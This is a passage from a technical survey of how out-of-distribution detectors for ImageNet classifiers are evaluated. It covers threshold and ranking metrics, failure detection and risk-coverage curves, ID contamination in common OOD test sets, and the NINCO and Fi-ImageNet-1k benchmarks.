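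Other papers also differ on which class is positive. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) counts ID as positive. In *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift* (2021), Thulasidasan, Thapa and colleagues count OOD as positive, as they say the work they compare against does. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark for medical images, declares OOD the positive class but describes FPR@95 as the false positive rate when 95% of the ID data is correctly classified. With OOD as positive, the false positives would be the remaining ID images, so the rate would be 5% for every detector. The description makes sense only if ID is positive. Readers comparing two published figures can check the evaluation code to see which group of images sets the threshold.

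Both quantities are useful. A developer can set the threshold for the ID-positive version with ID images alone. The OOD-positive version needs OOD images to set its threshold, but it measures how many ID images the system must reject to catch nearly all the OOD ones. This matters when missing an anomaly has serious consequences.

The same problem affects detection error, a third threshold metric that some papers report. It is the average of the two error rates at the threshold that makes that average smallest, so it describes the best a user could have done with hindsight. For the nine images, the detection error was 0.225.

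### How precise an FPR@95 figure is

For a fixed threshold, each OOD image either passes or fails, so FPR@95 is a simple proportion. If the true rate is $p$ and the set has $n$ images, the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} \leq \frac{1}{2\sqrt{n}}$$

The product $p(1-p)$ is never more than one quarter, which gives the bound on the right. Rozumnyi and colleagues apply it to their own benchmark of 655 images, where the standard error is at most 1.95 points and a 95% interval extends less than 3.9 points either way. To check this, they also drew 1,000 random subsets of 655 images from each of the larger benchmarks they compared. The subsets' FPR@95 had a standard deviation of 1.39 to 1.80 points, and its average was within 0.13 points of the full set's. A small test set therefore makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it.

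Noise of two points matters little when comparing benchmarks that differ by 17 points, but it matters more when comparing detectors. On the ResNet-50 backbone, the best detector beat the runner-up by 2.1 points, or about 14 images out of 655. Both detectors scored the same images, so only the images on which they disagree help show which is better. If they disagreed on 20 images and the winner was right on 17 of them, the lead of 14 would be hard to explain by chance. If they disagreed on 60 and the split was 37 to 23, the same lead would be 1.8 standard errors. Picking the winner from 21 detectors after seeing the results also makes a lucky lead more likely.

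The formula treats the threshold as known, but the tester estimates it from ID images. With 45,000 of them, the true acceptance rate at the chosen threshold has a standard error of 0.10 points around 95%. In the equal-spread example above, the ROC curve is shallow at that point, so raising ID acceptance by one point raises OOD acceptance by 3.8 points. Estimating the threshold therefore adds an error of about 0.4 points to FPR@95. This is small compared with the 1.9-point error from 655 OOD images, but not compared with the 0.65-point error from NINCO's 5,879 images. If the threshold is set with only 500 ID images, this error grows to 3.7 points.

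### A metric for the gap between the scores

FPR@95 says nothing about how carefully a user must place the threshold. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues, whose criticism of AUROC came up earlier, designed the Area Under the Threshold Curve (AUTC) to cover this. The scores first have to lie between 0 and 1, for instance by subtracting the lowest score in the test and dividing by the range. AUTC then averages the two error rates over all thresholds, spaced evenly along the score scale:

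$$\text{AUTC} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\int_0^1 P(S_{\text{in}} < t)\,dt + \int_0^1 P(S_{\text{out}} \geq t)\,dt\right) = \frac{1 - (\bar S_{\text{in}} - \bar S_{\text{out}})}{2}$$

The second form holds because the area under $P(S \geq t)$ is the mean score. AUTC therefore depends only on how far the mean ID score exceeds the mean OOD score, and a larger difference gives a lower, better AUTC. It is 0 if every ID image scores 1 and every OOD image scores 0, and 0.5 if the means are equal. An ID image with a middling score makes AUTC worse even if it scores higher than every OOD image.

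This is also why stretching the scale has such a large effect on AUTC. For the nine images, AUTC is 0.33. Passing the scores through a steep S-shaped function centred on 0.55, which pushes high scores towards 1 and low scores towards 0, lowers it to nearly 0.225. A single extreme score can raise it. Suppose we add a tenth image, which is ID and has a score of 4.95. The detector ranks it correctly, so AUROC rises from 0.80 to 0.83. But the new maximum squeezes the other nine scores into the bottom fifth of the scale, and AUTC worsens to 0.40. This can easily happen with energy scores, which have no natural upper limit, and Mahalanobis scores, which have no natural lower limit. AUTC is informative if users set thresholds on a fixed scale that all the detectors share, but this is rarely the case for the detectors on ImageNet benchmarks.

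### Precision when OOD images are rare

Precision depends on how many OOD images there are, unlike AUROC and FPR@95. If OOD is the positive class, precision is the share of rejected images that are OOD, and recall is the share of OOD images that the detector rejects. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) averages precision over all levels of recall.

A common way to compute it is to go through the images from the lowest score upwards, note the precision at each OOD image, and average these values. Of the nine images, the first two are OOD, so precision is 1 at each. The third OOD image is fourth overall (3/4) and the last is seventh (4/7), so the average is 0.83. If each ID image appeared ten times, the third OOD image would come after ten ID images (3/13) and the last after thirty (4/34). The average would fall to 0.59, while AUROC would stay at 0.80.

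On ImageNet benchmarks, the share of OOD images depends on which OOD dataset the organisers paired with the ID images. The table shows results for one hypothetical detector with an AUROC of 0.90 and an FPR@95 of 43%, whose scores are normally distributed with the same spread for ID and OOD images. Only the numbers of images vary. SSB-hard contains 49,000 images from classes outside ImageNet-1K.

| ID and OOD images | Share OOD | AUPR, OOD positive | AUPR, ID positive |
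|---|---|---|---|
| 45,000 and 49,000 (SSB-hard) | 52% | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| 45,000 and 5,879 (NINCO) | 12% | 0.63 | 0.98 |
| 48,365 and 655 (Rozumnyi and colleagues) | 1.3% | 0.24 | above 0.99 |
| 999 to 1 | 0.1% | 0.04 | above 0.99 |

A detector with random scores has an AUPR equal to the share of positive images, so the 0.24 in the third row is far better than chance, and the 0.98 in the second row is less impressive than it looks. Yang and colleagues report AUPR with ID as positive, which other papers call AUPR-In. *OpenMIBOOD* computes AUPR with each class as positive and reports the harmonic mean of the two as a balanced figure. This mean still depends on the test set, and for the detector in the table it drops from 0.90 with SSB-hard to 0.77 with NINCO. Thulasidasan and colleagues kept their ID and OOD sets the same size and left AUPR out. Equal sizes make AUPR comparable between test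 sets, but AUPR measured that way is a poor guide to performance in a system that sees one anomaly in a thousand images.

Consider such a system. Out of a million images, 1,000 are OOD, and the detector catches 80% of these while rejecting 5% of the ID images. It raises 800 correct alarms and 49,950 false ones:

$$\text{Precision} = \frac{0.001 \times 0.80}{0.001 \times 0.80 + 0.999 \times 0.05} \approx 1.6\%$$

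A person checking the alarms would look at 63 images for each real anomaly found. Yet if the scores of anomalous and ordinary images are both normally distributed with equal spread, this detector has an AUROC of 0.96 and an FPR@95 of 20%, which would be a strong result on a hard benchmark.

Even a detector that catches all 1,000 OOD images has a precision of only 2.0% if its threshold rejects 5% of the ID images, so the threshold has to change. If the user of the original detector lowers it until half of the alarms are correct, the detector catches only about 12% of the OOD images. To catch 80% with half of the alarms correct, a detector may reject no more than 0.08% of the ID images, which requires an AUROC of about 0.998. For rare anomalies, the important part of the ROC curve is therefore the end where almost every ID image passes, and FPR@95 gives little information about it.

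A detector with low precision can still be useful. Only 0.02% of the images it accepts are OOD, down from 0.1% before filtering. If rejected images are simply sent to a slower and better classifier, 50,000 false alarms in a million images may be acceptable. Some of those false alarms may also help, because the original classifier would have mislabeled some of the rejected ID images.

### Catching wrong predictions, whatever their cause

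Jaeger and colleagues base a general criticism of OOD benchmarks on that last point. Papers on OOD detection usually begin by saying that classifiers fail silently on unfamiliar inputs and that a detector should catch these failures, but the benchmark then tests whether the detector can tell which dataset an image came from. Jaeger and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary classifier for apes and bears. A photograph of a meerkat or a house number is OOD, and any answer the classifier gives is wrong. But if the classifier mistakes an ordinary ape for a bear, the standard test still counts the photograph as ID and rewards the detector for accepting it.

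They propose testing against the classifier's mistakes instead. In this task, called failure detection, an image counts as a failure if the classifier predicts the wrong label, and OOD images always count as failures. They accept the usual OOD label for anomaly detection, where there may be no classifier whose mistakes matter.

The error counts support their view of what a user needs. The strongest classifier that Rozumnyi and colleagues tested gets 91.5% of ImageNet validation images right, measured against corrected labels. At that accuracy, the million images above would include about 85,000 misclassified ID images and only 1,000 OOD images. Even if the detector rejected ID images at random, about 4,200 of its 49,950 false alarms would be images the classifier got wrong, five times the number of OOD images the detector catches.

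Moving from OOD detection to failure detection can also reverse the ranking of two scores. In the earlier example of the ambiguous dog, the low softmax probability was an error for OOD detection, and the maximum logit corrected it. But a classifier that gives two breeds similar probabilities will often choose the wrong one, so a low score for the dog is appropriate for failure detection. The maximum logit gives the dog a high score, which doesn't warn the user that the prediction may be wrong.

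### Risk and coverage

Some methods change the classifier as well as the score, so failure detection needs a metric that takes accuracy into account. The usual choice is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which comes from selective classification, the study of classifiers that may decline to answer. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) gives the standard definitions of coverage as the share of inputs the system keeps and selective risk as the average loss on those inputs, which is normally their error rate. The curve plots this risk against coverage, which rises from 0 to 1 as the threshold falls. AURC is therefore the error rate among the kept images, averaged over all levels of coverage. Lower is better, and a method can improve its AURC either by ranking mistakes lower or by making fewer of them.

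Jaeger and colleagues used AURC to compare methods from four research areas that had mostly used separate tests. They trained classifiers on six datasets: house numbers, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, animals from camera traps, tissue slides, and BREEDS, which sorts ImageNet photographs into 13 broad classes. The test images included ordinary images, unseen subclasses of known classes, images with 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths, and new classes. Each method ran on a convolutional network, a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet, or both, and most results are averages over five training runs. In the tests with new classes, they removed misclassified ID images so that the classifier's mistakes would not affect the result.

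No method beat the softmax baseline across the whole range of failures. The baseline here means the maximum softmax probability, taken either from one pass through the network or from an average over 50 passes with randomly disabled units (Monte Carlo dropout). These are the AURC values, multiplied by 1,000, for the vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100, with a single pass for the softmax score:

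| Test images | Maximum softmax probability | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test images | 14.2 | 21.4 |
| Unseen subclasses of known classes | 70.0 | 158 |
| Corrupted images | 69.0 | 83.4 |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 238 | 219 |
| House numbers | 456 | 470 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 255 | 222 |

Error rates can't be compared across rows, because a test with many OOD images has a high error rate whatever the method. Within rows, the softmax score is clearly ahead wherever the classes are known, but results for new classes are mixed. In this table the Mahalanobis score is ahead on CIFAR-10, which Jaeger and colleagues count as near-OOD, and behind on house numbers, which they count as far-OOD. This differs from their conclusion that OOD methods are best on far-OOD images and mostly lose their advantage on near-OOD ones. The evidence is firmer that a detector's success on new classes does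 not carry over to the classifier's ordinary mistakes.

AURC can favor a different method than AUROC because it also reflects the classifier's accuracy. The paper that introduced ConfidNet, which trains an extra network to predict whether the classifier is right, reported a better AUROC than Monte Carlo dropout for separating correct from wrong predictions. Jaeger and colleagues reproduced this result on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. But dropout also makes the classifier more accurate, and on CIFAR-100 its AURC is 67.0, against 72.7 for ConfidNet (lower is better). A user of the dropout system would meet fewer silent failures, even though it ranks failures less well.

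The softmax baseline did well partly because it was computed at 64-bit precision. The rounding problem described earlier persists at the standard 32 bits, especially for a confident vision transformer. On BREEDS, rounding at 32 bits affected 53% of the images and worsened the baseline's AURC from 1.9 to 4.6. The maximum logit, which needs no softmax, scored 3.5, so the baseline easily beat it at 64 bits but would have lost at 32. Published comparisons that show a weak softmax baseline on a transformer may therefore reflect rounding, which can be fixed by converting the logits to 64 bits or dividing them by a temperature before applying the softmax.

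### Repairs to the risk-coverage metrics

Jaeger and colleagues found faults in two earlier implementations of AURC. One treated images with equal scores as separate steps, so the result depended on the arbitrary order of ties. The other let the risk drop to zero beyond the last step of the curve, which favoured methods that give many images the same top score. They also rejected excess AURC, a variant that subtracts the effect of the classifier's accuracy, because it measures only the ranking, which is the problem AURC was meant to solve.

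A deeper problem is the weight that AURC gives to mistakes with very high scores. Suppose a classifier gets eight of ten images right. Detector A gives one mistake the highest score and the other the lowest, while detector B ranks the two mistakes fifth and sixth. Both have an AUROC of 0.5 for separating correct predictions from mistakes. But A's top-ranked mistake makes the risk 100% when the system keeps one image, 50% when it keeps two and 33% when it keeps three. Averaged over the ten levels of coverage, the risk is 30% for A and 15% for B.

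*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) replaces selective risk with generalized risk, the share of all images that are both wrong and kept. The area under the new curve is called AUGRC. With $a$ for the classifier's accuracy and $\text{AUROC}_f$ for the AUROC between correct and wrong predictions,

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1 - \text{AUROC}_f)\,a(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

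The formula can be derived by using one random image's score as the threshold and finding the probability that a second random image is a mistake that gets through. If the first image is a correct prediction and the second a mistake, which has probability $a(1-a)$, the mistake gets through whenever the detector ranks the pair wrongly. If both are mistakes, the second has the higher score half the time and gets through. Detectors A and B both have an AUGRC of 0.10.

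Whether A and B are equally good depends on the user. Someone who keeps only the most confident tenth of the images would get a wrong answer from A and a correct one from B, so AURC ranks the two correctly for that person. AUGRC suits someone who measures accepted mistakes as a fraction of all images, including the rejected ones. If the user already knows what coverage she needs, the risk at that coverage is more informative than either area.

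A practitioner still has to choose the threshold from a limited sample. Jaeger and colleagues tried an algorithm by Geifman and El-Yaniv that uses labelled validation images to find the highest coverage at which the risk stays below a chosen limit with a chosen probability. With ConfidNet on CIFAR-100 and a limit of 15%, the guarantee held on ordinary test images but failed on corrupted ones, because the validation images contained no corruption.

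Later work supports the main finding with newer detectors. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, used both AURC and AUGRC on CIFAR-10, two versions of CIFAR-100, and Tiny ImageNet. Because average ranks can differ by chance, they identified groups of detectors that did not differ significantly from the winner in a statistical test. Simple scores based on the class probabilities dominated the detection of misclassified ID images on both convolutional networks and vision transformers. For OOD images, the leading group depended on the backbone and on how far the images were from the ID classes. On convolutional networks, scores based on the margin between classes led for near-OOD images, and scores based on the geometry of the features caught up as that distance grew. On vision transformers,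 the leading scores were mainly those that use the residual of the feature vector, as ViM does.

These experiments use at most 200 classes, in Tiny ImageNet. ImageNet-1K has many look-alike classes, which make the softmax score worse at detecting OOD images but should make low scores more useful for finding the classifier's own mistakes.

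## Which images count as outside ImageNet

All the metrics above assume that images are correctly labeled "ID" or "OOD", but these labels are often wrong when ImageNet-1K is the ID data. Its 1,000 classes include animals, food, tools, vehicles, buildings and landscapes, so almost any large collection of photographs contains some of them. If a photograph of one of these classes ends up in an OOD set, the benchmark counts an error when a detector correctly accepts it as ID.

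### Where the test sets come from

Researchers usually build an OOD set by taking an existing collection and trying to leave out whatever overlaps with ImageNet-1K. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) reviewed the sets in common use and added a new one, NINCO. Several sets come from ImageNet-21K, which has about 21,800 classes and contains ImageNet-1K. Both take their classes from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns in a tree from general to specific. The last column of the table shows how Zhang and colleagues group the sets in OpenOOD v1.5.

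| OOD set | Source | Images | Selection rule | OpenOOD v1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | iNaturalist, a site for nature observations | 10,000 | 110 plant species outside the 1,000 classes | Far |
| Places | Places365 scene photographs | About 10,000 | 50 scene categories considered absent from ImageNet-1K | Not used |
| Textures | A texture-recognition dataset | 5,640 | All 47 patterns in the dataset | Far |
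| OpenImage-O | The OpenImages test set | 17,632 | Images that human labellers marked as OOD | Far |
| ImageNet-O | ImageNet-21K | 2,000 | Images from other classes that a ResNet-50 confidently assigns to an ImageNet-1K class | Not used |
| Species | iNaturalist | 700,000 | 1,316 species considered absent from ImageNet-21K | Not used |
| SSB-hard | ImageNet-21K | 49,000 | Classes close to ImageNet-1K classes in the WordNet tree | Near |
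| NINCO | Species, Flickr and other collections | 5,879 | 64 classes, with a manual check of every image | Near |

Most of these rules work on category names, so they say little about what else appears in a particular photograph.

The rule for ImageNet-O has a different drawback. It selects images on which a ResNet-50 was confident, so a detector that relies on a ResNet-50's confidence is bound to do badly. When Rozumnyi and colleagues ran their 21 post-hoc detectors on a ResNet-50, even the best accepted 69.2% of ImageNet-O at the 95% threshold, compared with 44.9% of OpenImage-O. Part of that difference arises because ImageNet-O's images were chosen to match one network's mistakes, so the dataset is a poor basis for comparing a ResNet-50 with other backbones.

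### Contamination by category and by accident

Bitterwolf and colleagues apply the usual definition of out-of-distribution (OOD) strictly, so an image does not count as OOD if it contains an in-distribution (ID) object, even in the background. Such an image in an OOD set is a case of ID contamination.

Contamination is categorical when a whole category of the source collection overlaps with an ImageNet class. Places has categories for hayfields and cornfields, and ImageNet has classes for hay and corn. The lagoons in Places fall under the ImageNet classes for seashores and lakeshores, and most of the underwater scenes show coral reefs or scuba divers, which also have ImageNet classes. The largest group in Species is fungi, most of which belong to the ImageNet class "mushroom".

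Contamination is incidental when a category is validly OOD but a particular photograph in it also shows an ID object. A picture labelled "sky" may include a plane, a photograph of a table knife often includes a plate, and the striped images in Textures often show a zebra. These cases cannot be found by comparing lists of category names.

Comparing a dataset's categories with ImageNet classes can miss many ID images. An earlier attempt to clean Textures removed four patterns that match ImageNet classes: bubbly, honeycombed, cobwebbed and spiralled. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that this lowered the share of ID images only from 25.6% to 20.0%.

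Excluding the 1,000 ImageNet-1K classes from ImageNet-21K still leaves some images that belong to those classes. ImageNet-21K contains both general and specific WordNet entries, and its classes overlap in ways that the WordNet tree does not show. For example, "police dog" is neither above nor below any other dog class in the tree, yet most of its photographs show German shepherds, which have their own class in ImageNet-1K. Similarly, ImageNet-O includes pickles, which overlap with the ImageNet-1K class "cucumber", and the Semantic Shift Benchmark, the source of SSB-hard, includes rainbow lorikeets, which belong to the class "lorikeet".

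Bitterwolf and colleagues drew 400 random images from each set and searched them for ID objects. They ignored unclear cases, which were at most 6.7% of any sample. ID images made up 59.5% of Places, 57.0% of Species, 41.6% of SSB-hard and 20.2% of ImageNet-O, but only 4.9% of OpenImage-O and 2.5% of the iNaturalist plants.

A sample of 400 gives a standard error of at most 2.5 points, so the figure for Places cannot be due to chance. Judgement is a larger source of uncertainty, because someone who counts only the main subject of a photograph would find fewer ID images than someone who also searches the background.

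### How a correct answer becomes an error

Contamination raises the error rate of every classifier, but it does so most for good ones. Bitterwolf and colleagues illustrate this with a vision transformer (ViT) and a weaker ResNet-50, using the maximum softmax probability as the score. For both networks, the 95% threshold is a probability of 38%.

One image in an OOD set shows an empty desert road with a pole beside it, and "pole" is an ImageNet class. The ViT recognises the pole with high confidence and accepts the image, which the benchmark records as a false positive. The ResNet-50 doesn't recognise anything, so its confidence is low and the benchmark records a correct rejection. Another image shows a flying fox, a large bat outside ImageNet, with oranges in the background. The ViT correctly recognises the oranges, but the benchmark counts this as an error. The ResNet-50 classifies the bat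 as a squirrel monkey, but with such low confidence that the benchmark counts the image as correctly rejected.

Let $c$ be the share of contaminating images in an OOD set, $a$ the share of those that a detector accepts, and $q$ the share of genuine OOD images that it accepts. The benchmark then reports

$$\text{FPR@95} = c\,a + (1-c)\,q$$

Only $q$, the fraction of genuine OOD images that a detector accepts, measures mistakes. A detector should have a high $a$, the fraction of contaminating images it accepts, but a high $a$ raises the reported FPR@95. Suppose 40% of a set is contaminated. A strong detector accepts 90% of the contaminating images and 20% of the genuine OOD images, while a weak one accepts 60% and 30%. The strong detector is better on both kinds of image, but its reported FPR@95 is 48%, compared with 42% for the weak one.

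On real data, contamination narrowed the differences between detectors. Bitterwolf and colleagues measured FPR@95 for one ViT before and after removing the contaminating images from their samples. On Species, removing them lowered FPR@95 by 25.6 points for the softmax score and 33.2 points for the Mahalanobis score. On Places, the reductions were 19.6 and 26.3 points. Contamination had therefore hidden about seven points of the Mahalanobis score's advantage. On Species, more than 85% of the "false positives" of one strong detector contained ID objects.

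Contamination also affects the near-OOD results in OpenOOD v1.5, which are the average of the scores on SSB-hard and NINCO. NINCO is clean, but about 42% of SSB-hard is contaminated.

### What a perfect detector would score

The same formula gives the score of a perfect detector. Such a detector rejects every genuine OOD image, so $q = 0$. Suppose it also scores contaminating images exactly like ordinary ID images, so that it accepts 95% of them. On Places, its FPR@95 is

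$$0.595 \times 0.95 + 0.405 \times 0 \approx 57\%$$

AUROC is again a weighted average over the two parts of the set, with 1 for the genuine OOD images and 0.5 for the contaminating ones:

$$0.405 \times 1 + 0.595 \times 0.5 \approx 0.70$$

Rozumnyi and colleagues report an FPR@95 of 25.3% on Places, well below the minimum of about 57% that this reasoning implies, and an AUROC of 94.6%. Both figures are for EVA02-L, a large vision transformer and the most accurate classifier in their study, and each comes from whichever of the 21 detectors did best on that metric. The table makes the same comparison for the other audited sets, in percent.

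| OOD set | ID images in the audit | FPR@95, perfect detector | FPR@95, EVA02-L | AUROC, perfect detector | AUROC, EVA02-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 98.8 | 99.8 |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9 | 4.7 | 5.8 | 97.6 | 98.8 |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2 | 19.2 | 18.0 | 89.9 | 95.8 |
| Textures | 25.6 | 24.3 | 21.2 | 87.2 | 94.1 |
| SSB-hard | 41.6 | 39.5 | 33.1 | 79.2 | 92.7 |
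| Species | 57.0 | 54.2 | 40.2 | 71.5 | 88.4 |
| Places | 59.5 | 56.5 | 25.3 | 70.3 | 94.6 |

EVA02-L has a higher AUROC than the supposedly perfect detector on all seven sets and a lower FPR@95 on six. It therefore cannot be giving the contaminating images scores like those of ordinary ID images.

Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested EVA02-L on the cleaned samples from the 2023 audit, which makes it possible to estimate how the contaminating images do score. ViM had the best AUROC both on the full Places set (94.6%) and on the 153 Places images that remained after cleaning (98.3%). If the audit's 59.5% holds for the full set, the AUROC for the contaminating images alone is

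$$\frac{0.946 - 0.405 \times 0.983}{0.595} \approx 0.92$$

A random ImageNet validation image thus scores higher than a contaminating Places image 92% of the time, although both supposedly show an ImageNet object. The FPR@95 figures similarly imply that the detector with the best result on the full set accepted at most about 36% of the contaminating images, far below the 95% in the calculation.

The most likely reason is that a photograph can contain an ID object without looking like a typical picture of it. ImageNet photographs usually have the labelled object as their subject, and a post-hoc score summarises the whole image. A small pole beside a desert road may have little effect on the score, and a whole cornfield may look unlike the training photographs of corn. Species fits this explanation, because its contaminating images are mostly close views of mushrooms and other organisms that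 belong to ImageNet classes. The same calculation gives an AUROC of 82% for them, which is closer to the 50% expected of ordinary ID images but still well above it.

Another possible reason is that the two collections differ in image processing or style. Rozumnyi and colleagues warn that images from outside the ImageNet collection process may differ in ways that a detector can exploit. If all Places photographs share such a difference, it lowers the scores of both contaminating and genuine OOD images. Comparing the scores of seashore photographs from Places and ImageNet would help separate this effect from that of the scenes' unusual composition.

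Choosing the best of 21 detectors also contributes to the gap, because on a contaminated set it favours detectors that reject ID objects in unusual settings. NNGuide, which combines features and logits as ViM does, has the lowest FPR@95 on Places, but a Mahalanobis variant has the lowest on the cleaned sample. The best detector changes on seven of the eleven sets that Rozumnyi and colleagues tested in both original and cleaned form. But this choice can't create the gap by itself, because at least one detector must reject most of the contaminating images.

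The 57% is therefore the FPR@95 of a detector that meets the strict definition of Bitterwolf and colleagues and recognises ID objects wherever they appear, and real detectors can score lower. On Places, a fall from 65%, the best result with a ResNet-50, to 57% could be entirely an improvement by that definition. Any further fall means that the detector is rejecting images that contain ID objects. Someone who cares only about the main subject of a photograph could count some of those rejections as correct. The score on Places can't be used to decide between these views, so a difference between two detectors there is hard to interpret.

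Cleaning lowered the best FPR@95 of EVA02-L on all eleven sets, from an average of 22.6% to 12.2%. It also changed which sets look hard. The rate fell from 30.0% to 7.3% on SSB-easy, the companion to SSB-hard with more distant classes, so most of that set's apparent difficulty came from contamination. On SSB-hard, it fell only from 33.1% to 24.0%. Each cleaned sample has 151 to 383 images, enough to show changes this large but too few to rank detectors with similar scores.

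### Cleaning by hand

Bitterwolf and colleagues concluded that building a clean and difficult OOD set for ImageNet requires a person to look at every image. An automatic filter would have to find all the ID objects, which is the problem the set is meant to test.

NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects") was built by starting with categories instead of images. It draws 35 categories from Species and 29 from food photographs, household objects, scenes and other sources. Each category was checked against WordNet definitions, biological classifications and Wikipedia, and excluded if it fitted any of the keywords for an ImageNet class. The Sumatran orangutan was excluded because the word "orangutan" in ImageNet's class covers it, even though the scientific name there refers only to the Bornean species. The northern elephant seal was kept because it is not a sea lion, which has visible ears.

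They then inspected every photograph, with a ViT's top five ImageNet predictions shown beside it as a reminder. They removed an image if any part of an ID object was visible, or if they could not tell. They also removed images in which the intended object was missing, such as photographs of animal tracks. They did this themselves instead of hiring crowd workers so that they could research difficult cases and decide them consistently.

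Removing doubtful images avoids the argument about backgrounds, since every image left in NINCO is OOD under either view. But the set no longer resembles an ordinary stream of unfamiliar photographs, many of which would have a chair or a car somewhere in them. The categories aren't a random sample either, and Bitterwolf and colleagues point out that there is no way to draw one from all the concepts a system might encounter.

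They therefore recommend reporting results for each category as well as the average. The best combination in their study, a ViT with the Mahalanobis score, had an average FPR@95 of 27.5% over the 64 categories, compared with 51.9% for the softmax score on the same ViT. This detector made no errors in some categories but accepted nearly every image in others. It accepted 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, which the classifier often took for sea lions, and 91% of the cat-faced spiders. People might struggle with those categories too, but the detector also accepted 84% of the doughnuts, which the classifier confused with bagels.

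The photographs contain enough information to distinguish fur seals from sea lions. A ViT trained to recognise the ImageNet-21K classes, which include fur seals, labelled 92% of the fur seal photographs correctly and only 6% as sea lions. A network trained only on the 1,000 classes may not use that information.

NINCO comes with 17 sets of artificial images that any detector should reject, such as plain black, white or grey pictures and several kinds of noise. A covered or broken camera could produce some of these. Bitterwolf and colleagues say a detector fails a test if it accepts more than 10% of the images, and they exclude these results from the average.

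Detectors that do well on photographs often fail these tests. ViM, the Mahalanobis score and the relative Mahalanobis score each failed several tests on at least 21 of 26 networks. With one ConvNeXt, a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the Mahalanobis score accepted every black, white and grey image, while the softmax score, which was weaker on many photographs, rejected them all. A detector with a good average on NINCO may therefore still accept images produced by a simple camera fault.

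### Images from ImageNet's own validation set

The ID images can also be contaminated, like the photograph of the Denison barb in ImageNet's validation set. In September 2026, Rozumnyi and colleagues turned 655 such photographs into an OOD set, Fi-ImageNet-1k.

They started from ReImageNet, a project that had relabelled all 50,000 validation images and left 2,597 without a class. ReImageNet's annotators had marked 474 of these as showing no ImageNet class and the other 2,123 as uncertain. For each image, Rozumnyi and colleagues gave new annotators five kinds of evidence:

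- a description of the image by GPT-5.4, a multimodal language model
- the results of a reverse image search
- the original ImageNet label
- the ImageNet classes that a vision-language model ranked closest to the image
- the classes that earlier annotators had often confused with the original label

Two annotators first judged every image independently as OOD, ID or ambiguous, and proposed a specific name for any object they considered OOD. If their verdicts matched, the decision was final; otherwise, a third annotator joined them to review the image, which counted as ambiguous unless all three agreed. This process produced 655 OOD, 962 ID and 980 ambiguous images.

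The border of ImageNet is unclear, even to experienced annotators. Of the 474 images that ReImageNet's annotators had placed outside every class, the new annotators found a valid ImageNet object in 197, or 42%. Both groups were experienced and had software to help them. The disagreement suggests that a second team auditing Places would have selected a somewhat different set of 655, although it doesn't imply a similar error rate in that audit, because these photographs are unusually difficult.

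The OOD images cover 522 concepts. In 358 of the images, the object is closely related to the class on the original label, such as a black-footed cat labelled "lynx" or a diesel locomotive labelled "electric locomotive". The other 297 images include looser associations, such as a cloudy sky labelled "wool".

These 655 images also affect ordinary benchmarks, because they make up 1.3% of the 50,000 images in the validation set. A perfect detector would score them as low as the OOD images they are compared with, and AUROC counts each tie as half a correct pair, so its AUROC would be limited to about 99.3%. Real detectors accept most of the 655 images, so they lose less AUROC. Rozumnyi and colleagues remove both the OOD and the ambiguous images from the ID data, which leaves 48,365.

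Rozumnyi and colleagues found that Fi-ImageNet-1k was harder than each of the 14 other OOD sets they tested, for all eight of their main backbones. The lowest FPR@95 for any supervised classifier was 64.4%, from DINOv3-7B, a network trained without labels, after they had trained a final layer on ImageNet. None of the 22 additional classifiers they tested had a lower rate. Networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K did better than the same architectures trained only on ImageNet-1K, by an average of 4.7 points over seven pairs. The best result for EVA02-L was 65.0%, compared with 16.9% on NINCO. Vision-language models can do better when they have a list of outside class names, but that list is additional label information, so those results belong in a later comparison.

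### How to read a 65% error rate

Rozumnyi and colleagues see it as a strength that the ID and OOD photographs went through the same collection process, because a detector then has fewer differences in resolution or style to exploit. The low scores of contaminating images in Places show why that could matter.

The shared origin can't account for most of the difficulty, though, because images with a similar origin have a much lower error rate. ImageNet-21K images also come from web searches for WordNet keywords followed by human checks. The best FPR@95 for EVA02-L was 18.8% on ImageNet-OOD, a manually cleaned set from that source, and 24.0% on the cleaned sample of SSB-hard.

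The larger difference is in how the images were selected. Fi-ImageNet-1k contains only OOD photographs that human checkers had mistakenly accepted as showing a particular ImageNet class, and leaves out the far larger number that they rejected. A classifier trained on human labels is likely to make some of the same mistakes.

The detector may even have learned those mistakes directly, since ImageNet's training images came from the same process. If 1.3% of them also show objects from outside the 1,000 classes, about 16,000 training photographs have wrong labels. A network trained on several black-footed cats labelled "lynx" is likely to treat another one as ID. In such cases, the detector's output is consistent with its training data, and the error is in the labels.

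An FPR@95 of 65% is therefore a poor estimate of how often a system would accept unfamiliar images in general. NINCO is not a random sample of unfamiliar images either, but its images did not have to be deceptive to be included. Fi-ImageNet-1k is better suited to measuring progress on cases at the edge of the known classes, where other sets have few images. However, its 655 images are too few to reliably rank detectors with similar scores.

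Images that aren't close relatives of ImageNet classes can be difficult too. Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested eight vision-language models that compare each photograph with the names of the 1,000 classes. At the 95% threshold, the models accepted an average of 83.1% of the close relatives and 75.6% of the other images.

### A large benchmark outside ImageNet

The problems so far arise because someone has to work out what a web photograph contains after it is collected. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) avoid this in *ICONIC-444* by photographing known objects. Their dataset has more than 3.1 million images, about twice as many as ImageNet-1K, in 444 classes. The classes cover 387 kinds of food, including 12 types of wheat, and 57 kinds of other material, such as glass and stones.

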